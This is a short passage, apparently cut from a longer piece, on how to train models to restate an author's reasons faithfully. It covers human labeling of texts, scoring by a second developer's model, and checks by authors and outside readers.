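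This version would take more work, because someone has to identify the author's reasons. Models can't yet do that reliably, since four of them often disagreed about the main argument of the same public comment. People could label the reasons in a few thousand texts from both sides, and a model from another developer could score the restatements during training. Authors and outside readers would still need to check restatements of new texts, because a model trained on an automated score may learn the scorer's mistakes.
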